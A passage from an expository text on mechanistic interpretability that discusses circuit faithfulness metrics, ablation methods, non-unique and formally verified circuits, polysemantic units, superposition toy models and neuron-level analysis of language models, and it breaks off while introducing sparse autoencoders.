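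An average score can also hide a circuit's failures on individual inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the GPT-2 circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The score also depended on whether they averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network favours the right answer by 10 points on one image and 1 point on another, and the circuit favours it by 5 and 2. The circuit recovers 7 of the 11 points, or 64 per cent, but the percentages for the two images, 50 and 200, average 125 per cent. On a strict reading, a circuit that outperforms its network is unfaithful. The voted circuits of Anani and colleagues, which scored higher than the full ResNet-101, may be useful classifiers, but their scores don't show that they reproduce what the network does.

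"Minimal" can also mean different things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that takes two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It combines six parts by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Part $v_1$ carries $x_2$, parts $v_2$ and $v_3$ both carry $x_1$, parts $v_4$ and $v_5$ both carry $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is simply $x_2$. Each of these circuits gives the same output on every input:

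| Circuit | Sense in which it is minimal |
|---|---|
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Removing any one part breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Removing any part or set of parts breaks it |
| $v_1$ | No faithful circuit is smaller |

A search that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, could get no further than the circuit in the first row. The other two circuits are both perfectly faithful and have no unnecessary parts, yet they share no parts and compute the answer differently. The smallest faithful circuit is also not the most complete one. In the tow truck example, it would leave out one of the network's two mechanisms.

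### What to put in place of a removed unit

All these results depend on what replaces the activity of an ablated unit. *Zero ablation* sets it to zero, *mean ablation* to its average over a set of images, and *resample ablation* to its value on another, randomly chosen image. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the current image, and the tester wants to measure the effect of this deletion. It may also insert false information, which they call "spoofing", and so put the network into a state that no training image produced.

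Spoofing takes a particular form in a convolutional network because the replacement fills a whole grid of positions. In an invented example, a curve unit has an activity of 10 at a tenth of all positions and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 1. A later unit takes its input from the curve unit through a 5x5 grid of weights, all equal to 1, and has a bias of −20. The grid is over a patch of blank sky.

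| Curve unit's activity | Input from the 25 positions | Later unit after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 25 | 5 |
| Resampled from an image with a curve here (five positions at 10) | 50 | 30 |

Mean ablation makes the curve unit weakly active at every position of every image, which no photograph would do. The later unit then becomes active everywhere. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their average did more damage than replacing them with zero, and used zero in all their ablation experiments. Resampling gives each unit a realistic grid of activations, but the grids of different units can contradict one another. For example, the curve unit may respond as if to the rim of a clock in a patch of sky where the line detectors are inactive.

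Setting one unit to zero is fairly harmless, since a ReLU often outputs zero anyway, but a test of faithfulness does this to everything outside the circuit at once. For the ResNet-101 circuits of Anani and colleagues, this meant setting about two thirds of the channels to zero. It's hard to imagine a photograph that would activate the watch-face units while leaving most units for edges, textures and backgrounds at exactly zero.

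In transformers, zero ablation tends to do more damage than mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The paper's explanation is that every component adds its output to a shared running total, and later components may depend on its usual contribution. Residual convolutional networks such as ResNet also add outputs together, so the result from Morcos and colleagues may not apply to every image network.

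Li and Janson address this by replacing the unit's output with the constant that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all the information the unit carried about the image, so any extra damage from another replacement must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 Small, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero, 33 per cent as much as the mean and 18 per cent as much as resampling. If image networks behave similarly, a large drop in performance after an ordinary ablation is due more to the replacement than to the loss of the unit's information.

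The choice of replacement value also partly defines the behaviour under study. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same procedure. When they varied the procedure for the GPT-2 circuit, its score, originally 87 per cent, ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent. They explain that averages and resampled values remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Suppose that all the photographs given to an image network show dogs. Replacing a unit's activity with its value on another dog photograph removes information about the breed but keeps the information that there is a dog, so it tests how the network tells a beagle from a collie. Setting the activity to zero removes both kinds of information, so it tests how the network recognizes a beagle at all. Either test is legitimate, but a claim about "the beagle circuit"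 is incomplete unless it specifies which was used.

A stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, also checks the interpretation of the parts that remain. It replaces a unit's activity with its value on any other input that is equivalent under the interpretation. If a unit signals only "a curve at this angle, here", the circuit should work just as well when the unit's activity on a cup is replaced with its activity on a wheel that has the same curve in the same place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early results, even one of the test's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper acknowledges that its circuits, which were validated by mean ablation, are therefore not as faithful as they could be.

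### Random circuits and predicted edits

Networks can tolerate a lot of damage but sometimes fail after a little, so the effect of removing a circuit is hard to interpret without a comparison. The usual comparison is with removing a random circuit of the same size. Żukowska and colleagues, for instance, use random pruning of connections as a lower bound. The random circuit should also have its units spread over the layers in the same way, because removing a circuit concentrated in an early layer can disrupt every layer after it.

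Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for single units, ablating either a unit or a random direction obtained by rotating the layer's basis. The effects of removing units were more concentrated on particular categories, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. The result of a comparison with random parts can therefore depend on what the tester measures.

Beating a random circuit is also a low standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits for different tasks from language models and found that they consisted largely of the same components. Removing these shared components harmed performance more than removing a random set of equal size, but revealed little about any one task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. A better comparison for a crocodile circuit is therefore the lizard circuit. If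 removing either one harms crocodile recognition equally, the search has found something common to reptiles, or perhaps to all images.

Predicting the effect of a weight edit is a more demanding test than ablation, and it led Olah and colleagues to call circuits falsifiable. In the simplified dog-head formula from earlier, lowering the inhibition strength from 1 to 0 should raise the response to a jumble of dog parts from 0 to 8 but leave the response to a clear head at 4. The prediction specifies a direction, a size and a case where the response should not change, and each could be wrong. Ablating the whole circuit would show only that the network's output depends on it. The hand-written copy of the curve circuit is an extreme version of the weight-edit test, because it replaces every weight at once.

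A circuit can also be used to predict a model's mistakes. The GPT-2 circuit finds the right name partly by detecting that the other name appears twice. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence that repeated the right name as well. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. The prediction is still better evidence than another ablation score, because they did not use such sentences to find the circuit.

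### When several circuits fit

More than one circuit might pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how often this happens in networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran every subset of neurons and connections as its own network and called a circuit perfect if it made no errors on the validation data.

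For each of the 85 perfect circuits, the team listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the neurons' activity. A circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The team also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that behave like its intermediate steps. To pass, a place had to respond correctly when the team swapped its values between inputs. The team tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with a combined 159 placements.

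As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training the same network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off at about four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

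These counts overstate the problem in some ways. Circuits were tested only for faithfulness, judged by the final answer. Many perfect circuits may differ only in connections that do nothing, which a minimality test would remove. If a network contains two separate mechanisms, a completeness test would reject each one alone and accept the pair. An XOR of two bits also has only four cases, so an explanation has little behaviour to match, and the decline with more gates suggests that richer behaviour leaves fewer possible explanations. All the networks were fully connected, whereas a filter in a convolutional network has the further constraint that it must work at every position. But the multiple readings of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because stricter tests of which parts belong to the circuit do not determine what those parts mean.

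Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it, even if others would do so equally well. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the choice to one, and it seems odd to reject a completely different account because it uses one more neuron. They see more promise in stricter causal criteria, which would also require a reason for each part left out, and in testing one explanation in many different ways.

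The pragmatic answer seems adequate for correcting a classifier's mistakes. It's less adequate for the original aim of reading the algorithm that a network runs, because two circuits that agree on every tested image may differ on the next one. Anani and colleagues report that their voted circuits converge when they repeat the procedure with different random seeds. This shows that their search method gives repeatable results, but a different method could still find another circuit that works equally well.

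### Circuits with a mathematical guarantee

Testing a circuit on a finite set of images doesn't show how it behaves on the inputs between them. Hadad and colleagues partly address this with neural network verification, in which a program tries to prove that no input in a given region can produce a forbidden output. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance in that region.

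The region consists of all images close to three given examples of one category. If $x_1,x_2,x_3$ are the examples, *f* is the network's score for the correct category and $f_C$ is the circuit's, the guarantee is

$$|f_C(z)-f(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every image } z \text{ with } \max_i|z_i-x_{j,i}|\le\varepsilon \text{ for some } j$$

Here *i* runs over the pixel values, so no pixel may change by more than ε. The search removes one unit at a time and keeps the removal only if the verifier can still prove the inequality. Hadad and colleagues compared this search with a version that checks only the three examples. Sizes in the table are averages over at least 100 circuits. All verified circuits satisfied the inequality over the whole region, and "holds throughout" gives the share of ordinary circuits that did.

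| Images | Units in the network | Ordinary circuit | Holds throughout | Verified circuit | Time for verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runways, for steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

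The runway network predicts a number instead of a category, so the comparison uses that number. In each case the verified circuit is only slightly larger than the ordinary one, so the extra reliability mostly requires more time than the ordinary searches, which took less than a second.

A second guarantee covers the values that replace the removed units. The verifier proves that the circuit stays within the tolerance on the given examples for any replacement values that some image in the region could produce, which removes the arbitrary choice between zero and the mean. This guarantee held for 46 per cent of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with zero ablation and 33 per cent of those found with mean ablation. Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, combining the two guarantees ensures that a faithful circuit stays faithful when units are added. A simple search that removes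 one unit at a time then ends with a circuit that would stop being faithful if any set of units were removed, as in the second row of the earlier XOR table.

A circuit with a guarantee can still be large. The CIFAR-10 circuits that withstood every allowed replacement kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, or 91 per cent, which simplifies the network very little. Circuits found with zero and mean ablation in the same experiment kept about 65 and 64 filters, so the guarantee was not the cause. Proving the first guarantee over a larger region, however, does make circuits grow. For handwritten digits, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the verified circuit from about 16 neurons to 29 of the 31. A proof about images close to three examples also does not cover a fourth photograph of the same kind of object, or establish what any unit means.

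Network size also limits exact verification, which gets harder very quickly as networks grow. The largest network here has 72 filters, while InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 units. The voting method of Anani and colleagues works on full-sized networks, but it guarantees that the circuit will stay the same under small changes to the example images, not that the circuit is faithful.

### Does the same circuit appear elsewhere?

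A circuit that recurs in independently trained networks is less likely to be a quirk of one network or one search. The universality claim in *Zoom In* covers both features and circuits, which need different evidence. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found some early features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, so ImageNet's many dog images can't be the only reason such features form.

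Olah and colleagues pointed out that similar responses do not prove that two networks share even a feature. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs. They thought a proper demonstration would characterize the feature carefully in each network, as the team did for curves in InceptionV1. The later finding that high-low frequency detectors appear at nearly the same relative depth in four networks strengthens the case that networks share those detectors. But curve and high-low frequency detectors both belong to early vision, where edges and textures are useful for almost any task, and Olah and colleagues did not know whether such cases were typical.

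To show that networks share wiring, an investigator would have to find matching features in several consecutive layers of each network and then show that the weights between those features have the same structure. Matching features alone aren't enough, because a detector can get its preferred direction either from its inputs or from the arrangement of its weights. Two networks could therefore contain identical high-low frequency detectors with different wiring. Experiments by Méloux and colleagues support this conclusion, since they found that even one small network can be consistent with many incompatible accounts of how it computes the same answer.

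The evidence for shared wiring is correspondingly limited and consists mainly of two results described earlier. Similar pairs of components underlie the high-low frequency detectors in several networks, and a single curve circuit has been traced in a vision transformer. Neither result covers deeper circuits, such as the one for dog heads.

Olah and colleagues thought the strongest evidence for universality would be a feature that artificial networks predicted and biologists then found in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), Zhiwei Ding and colleagues trained a model to predict how neurons in mice respond to images. They used it to generate varied images that should all excite the same neuron, then showed those images to the mice. For some neurons, one part of the visual field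 had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain a texture shifted to any position. The border between the two parts tended to follow the edges of objects where fine and coarse detail meet. The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors is striking but inexact, because those detectors respond to many different patterns on both sides. Similar responses also do not show that the mouse's neurons are connected the way InceptionV1's units are.

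## Why units with several meanings block circuit analysis

A label such as "curve detector" makes weights readable, but some units don't fit a single label. The best-known example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 (number 55 in the layer mixed4e), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues saw no subtle property common to all three. Images optimized to excite the unit contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

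A unit can respond to several things without blocking circuit analysis. The unit at the end of the dog-head circuit responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which are very different arrangements of pixels. But "dog head" describes both, and an investigator can interpret the unit's weights with that label alone. There is no similar label for everything that unit 4e:55 responds to.

The problem is worse when two units with several meanings are connected. If an earlier unit has five unrelated meanings and a later unit has another five, the grid of weights between them represents 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider these individually. Perhaps only one of the 25 helps the network, but the other 24 have the same weights because the two units have only one grid between them.

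The unhelpful connections also distort the weights around them. For example, a unit that detects trucks might have a weight of +1 from unit A, which responds to car fronts and cat faces. The weight is useful because trucks have similar fronts to cars, but it also lets cats excite the truck unit. Training can correct for this with a weight of −1 from unit B, which responds to whiskers.

| Photograph | From A | From B | Truck unit after ReLU |
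|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat | 4 | −4 | 0 |

An investigator who had labelled A a car detector would find that whiskers inhibit trucks, and might wonder why the network contrasts the two. The negative weight only cancels an error caused by A's second meaning. An automatic search has the same difficulty, because it would put A in the truck circuit, and ablating A to test that circuit would also damage whatever the network does with cats.

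In a second case from InceptionV1, the network separated two features and then mixed them again, which suggests that mixing isn't only a failure to learn features separately. A unit in the layer mixed4c detects cars cleanly, from windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate" and called the phenomenon superposition. They proposed that it saves units for more important tasks, and that a later layer can still retrieve the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

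For example, suppose unit P responds to pointed ears, unit Q responds to floppy ears, and a car excites both at 0.8. A later unit could retrieve the car signal by adding the activations of P and Q and subtracting 1.

| Photograph | P | Q | Later car unit after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with pointed ears | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog with floppy ears | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dog with one ear up and one down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

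Two units now carry three features, and the only casualty is the occasional lopsided dog, which registers as a car.

### The toy model of superposition

Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which appeared in September 2022 in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online series that builds on the Distill work. They trained very small networks on made-up features. This avoids a basic difficulty with InceptionV1, which is that nobody has a list of the features it represents. Each network receives *n* feature values, squeezes them into a smaller number *m* of hidden units, and tries to reconstruct the originals:

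$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Here *x* is the list of feature values and *b* a list of biases. Each column of *W* is the direction that one feature has among the hidden units. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$\text{loss}=\text{average over inputs of }\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network kept the *m* most important features, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depended on how often the features were present. In one experiment with five features and two hidden units, the network again kept only two features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent absence, it kept all five, spaced like the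 corners of a pentagon.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show why this works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart, each with a length of 1, and set the biases to zero. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

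The 1s on the diagonal map each feature to itself. The off-diagonal entries are *interference*, the amount by which one feature distorts the reading of another.

| Features present | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered exactly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features appear together, each is recovered at half strength, and when three do, they cancel out.

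The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third, which costs an error of 1 whenever the third is present. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average errors are

$$\text{sharing: } 1.5p^2+1.5p^3\qquad\qquad\text{dropping one: } p$$

| Probability *p* | Error from sharing | Error from dropping one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
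| 10% | 0.0165 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5625 | 0.5 |

Sharing is better whenever *p* is below about 46 per cent, and far better for rare features. Rarity matters only because it makes the features unlikely to occur together. If the three features never occurred together, only the top row of the earlier table would apply, and sharing would have no downside even if every image contained one of them.

The drawback is that neither hidden unit has a single meaning. The first unit's value rises with the first feature and falls with the other two, while the second unit's value rises with the second feature and falls with the third. Rotating the axes would not help, because three directions 120 degrees apart can't all lie along two perpendicular axes.

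This arrangement depends on the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features stored in a single dimension. If one feature pushes the unit up and the other pushes it down, ReLU(*h*) recovers the first and ReLU(−*h*) the second, except when both are present. The share of variation left unexplained shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer, whereas a readout without the ReLU always leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. The ReLU also makes superposition hard to read from the weights. In the three-feature example, the multiplied-out matrix shows each feature inhibiting the other two, but that inhibition changes nothing when a feature appears alone.

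Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how large the benefit can be in a close variant of the toy model. Their version treats all features as equally important, has no biases, and raises the readout to an odd power, such as a cube, instead of applying a ReLU. Cubing also suppresses interference, since an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 while a full response of 1 stays 1. With *d* hidden units and perpendicular directions, the network can reduce the error in proportion to *pd*. With overlapping directions, cubing, and features rarer than about one in $d^3$, the reduction is proportional to $pd^3$. For ten hidden units, that is a hundred times as much, apart from constant factors that the theorem does not specify. The advantage shrinks as features become more common and disappears, again apart from constants, when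 they are always present.

These results show that superposition can benefit a network, but they don't establish that InceptionV1 uses it. The toy network only stores features and returns them, while a layer of an image classifier has to compute new ones, such as a car from wheels and windows. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more units than a layer that only stores the answers. Capacity estimates based on storage may therefore be too high for a classifier.

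### Mixed units without superposition

A layer can have plenty of room and still contain mixed units. Take two features and two units, but turn the features' directions 45 degrees away from the units:

$$\text{unit 1}=0.71f_1-0.71f_2,\qquad \text{unit 2}=0.71f_1+0.71f_2$$

Both units respond to both features, although the features are perpendicular and don't interfere. Rotating the axes back by 45 degrees recovers each feature exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a decoder can still read each one, regardless of what single units respond to.

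Rotation probably does not fully explain why units in real image networks have several meanings. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to align with units. When Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer at random, its directions matched fewer concepts than the original units had. But that comparison shows only that units are better aligned than random directions, so a few features might still be rotated even if most are not.

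Mixed units can also arise by accident, which Shi and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity. Weights are random before training, so a unit may happen to respond slightly to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both responses, and it may do little to separate the features if they rarely occur together. Such overlaps are likely even when a layer has far more units than features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, about five pairs would share a unit, while about 900 units would have no feature.

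In other cases a unit may seem to have several meanings only because of how the investigator describes it. High-low frequency detectors, for instance, respond to such different images that someone who had not thought of a contrast in the level of detail could list several unrelated triggers. Olah and colleagues admit that the detectors confused them at first.

Cammarata has proposed another cause, called recursive generalization, in which a unit starts with one job and gradually takes on related ones. The example is a neuron in a language model that at first responded to the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a small extension of the one before, but the neuron's triggers would seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished neuron.

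These explanations have different remedies. If the layer is rotated, researchers only need to find the right rotation, and if they have misunderstood a unit, they need a better label for it. With superposition there are more features than units, so no relabelling or rotation can give each feature its own unit. The possibility of superposition is the main reason researchers began to train sparse autoencoders, which look for more directions than the layer has units.

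### Evidence from image classifiers

Few studies have counted the mixed units in convolutional networks, and the existing figures instead measure how many units researchers could interpret. Cammarata reports that almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret when the team first studied them. Olah estimates that the team understood a much smaller share of the later units than of the early ones. But a unit that nobody understands isn't necessarily polysemantic, because it might have one meaning that nobody has recognized.

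*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay of October 2026, describes an experiment on why InceptionV1's last layer was so hard to interpret. Cammarata found that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer became easy to interpret when the network used design improvements developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. If the original network had mixed meanings in its units because it had too few units, the mixing should have persisted, since the new version was no larger. Cammarata concludes that faults in the architecture had made the later layers overflow and that weak tools made them look worse.

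The essay also reports a test of what happens when a network has less capacity. In the toy model, a network with limited capacity either drops features or combines unrelated ones. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had coarser units instead. Where a large network had separate units for many specific cars, a small one had a single unit for cars of many kinds. The basic toy model could not have shown this because its features are independent, so no broader category can stand in for several of them. Photographs contain many such categories, which is a good reason to doubt that the toy model predicts what an image classifier does when its capacity is limited.

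This is the most direct evidence for a convolutional network, but it comes from one informal essay about one family of networks. The percentages also depend on what counts as easy to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who could predict a unit's strongest responses often failed to predict slightly weaker ones, so a unit that seems clear from its top images may be less clear over its whole range of responses.

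Cammarata also disputes both of the original cases. The car feature was thought to be stored among the dog units for later units to read back. But Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now writes that no later unit reads that combination. In terms of the earlier example, P and Q both respond to cars, but there is no later car unit. The dog units' response to cars would then be ordinary generalization and composition, not a way to save space. Cammarata adds that the team only ever saw one such circuit, and that nobody is known to have published a second.

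This is a serious objection, because there is no reason to call the mixture storage if no later unit reads the car feature from it. However, such a unit might be hard to find. It could collect the feature through many small weights, and investigators usually examine only the inputs with the largest weights. Searching for the combination as a direction would be a better test than checking the strongest connections unit by unit.

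The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes the new reading of 4e:55, the cat and car unit. On this account, the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, the kind of common property that Olah and colleagues had ruled out. A V is easy to picture in a cat's face and in the front of a car, but harder to picture in a cat's legs. Testing the unit with drawings could help decide between the two accounts, as it did for curves. If the unit responds to the V shape, a plain V should excite it strongly, and a cat's face with the V altered should excite it much less.

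Other researchers have looked for superposition through its possible side effects, such as vulnerability to adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that still make a network give the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues list this vulnerability among the phenomena that superposition might explain, citing Elhage and colleagues and later work by Gorton and Lewis (2025) and by Stevinson and colleagues (2026).

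The proposed mechanism follows from the arithmetic of interference. Suppose 200 features each overlap with the "truck" direction by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An attacker changes each one by only 0.03, always in the direction that raises the truck reading. The reading then rises by

$$200\times0.1\times0.03=0.6$$

which is more than half the effect of a real truck with a value of 1. Natural photographs would almost never change 200 features in such a coordinated way, so the network had little reason to guard against it in training. The attacker creates exactly the kind of coincidence that made sharing cheap.

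If superposition makes image classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples, then interference between features does practical harm. But adversarial examples alone can't establish that superposition is the cause, because even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer to store features in, can be fooled when many tiny pixel changes add up through its weights. To show that superposition is responsible, an experiment has to change how much features overlap and show that the vulnerability changes too, or use the overlaps to predict which attacks will succeed.

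### Single neurons in language models

Most of the recent evidence in favour of single units comes from neurons in the MLP layers of language models. These layers are fully connected and apply a non-linear operation to each neuron, much like the ReLU on each unit of InceptionV1. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement tasks, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". For each task, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences with a gradient method, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. On 40 held-out pairs, keeping about 200 neurons preserved the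 behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost abolished it. The neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as the feature circuits. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the output of the MLP layer, where a matrix of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's activity before that mixing and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. A more accurate gradient method closed the remaining gap.

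A small circuit can still contain units with several meanings. Two hundred neurons may be enough for verb agreement even if each also has unrelated functions in other sentences. Arora and colleagues show that an investigator can find the few neurons that matter to a task without first separating them into features. This is useful, but the investigator still has to work out what each neuron contributes.

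Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, address that problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

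Unit 4e:55 could be reinterpreted in the same way. It responds to cats and cars, among other things, but its weights into the next layer are the same whichever is present. If the later units it excites all respond to something like a V shape, then 4e:55 has a single meaning. If some use it to detect cats and others to detect cars, with further weights cancelling the unwanted effects, then the older account, in which it has several meanings, is closer to the truth.

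In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, since the two can have different meanings. Roughly 90 per cent of these cases have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results come from different models and tools, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Cammarata warns that the newer figure depends on how many weak responses one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

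*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Its sparsity test kept only the most active neurons for each word or word fragment and set the others to zero. In one Qwen model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialized blocks, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised prediction error by 2.9 per cent.

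inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then allowed the same 2.9 per cent increase in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. For someone tracing a circuit the number matters more than the share, since every active neuron is another part to explain.

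Some researchers do not accept Cammarata's conclusion. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that it misleads the public about the state of the field, because researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's point could hold even if each neuron has a single meaning, since knowing what every neuron responds to does not necessarily explain how they produce the model's behaviour together.

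Superposition may also be common in one part of a network and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. If features overlapped everywhere, interference would add too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved. If this reasoning holds for image networks, superposition is more likely in their narrow bottleneck layers than in the wider layers on either side. This fits what the circuits team found in InceptionV1, where bottleneck units were often so mixed that the team multiplied the weights through them to connect the wider layers directly.

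The experiments on language models don't show how clean the units of a convolutional network are. The closest parallel to the small circuits of Arora and colleagues is the pruning work of Hamblin and colleagues, which did not compare units with sparse-autoencoder features. The direct evidence that convolutional units can be clean throughout a network comes from Cammarata's improved InceptionV1, which required training a new network. Cammarata reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained. Whether or not this is because units have come to respond to neighbouring features, anyone tracing a circuit through the later layers of the original network still has to deal with units that have no simple label.

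## Separating mixed units after training

Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 has cleaner units, but it is a different network from the original. To study an existing network, researchers have tried to rewrite the activity of its mixed units in terms of features that each have one meaning. They most often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to represent a layer's activity with a few features from a long list.

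### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The encoder takes *x*, the activity of all the units in a layer, and computes a value $f_i$ for each feature. The decoder has a direction $u_i$ for each feature. It scales the directions by these values and adds them up to rebuild *x*:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,u_i$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

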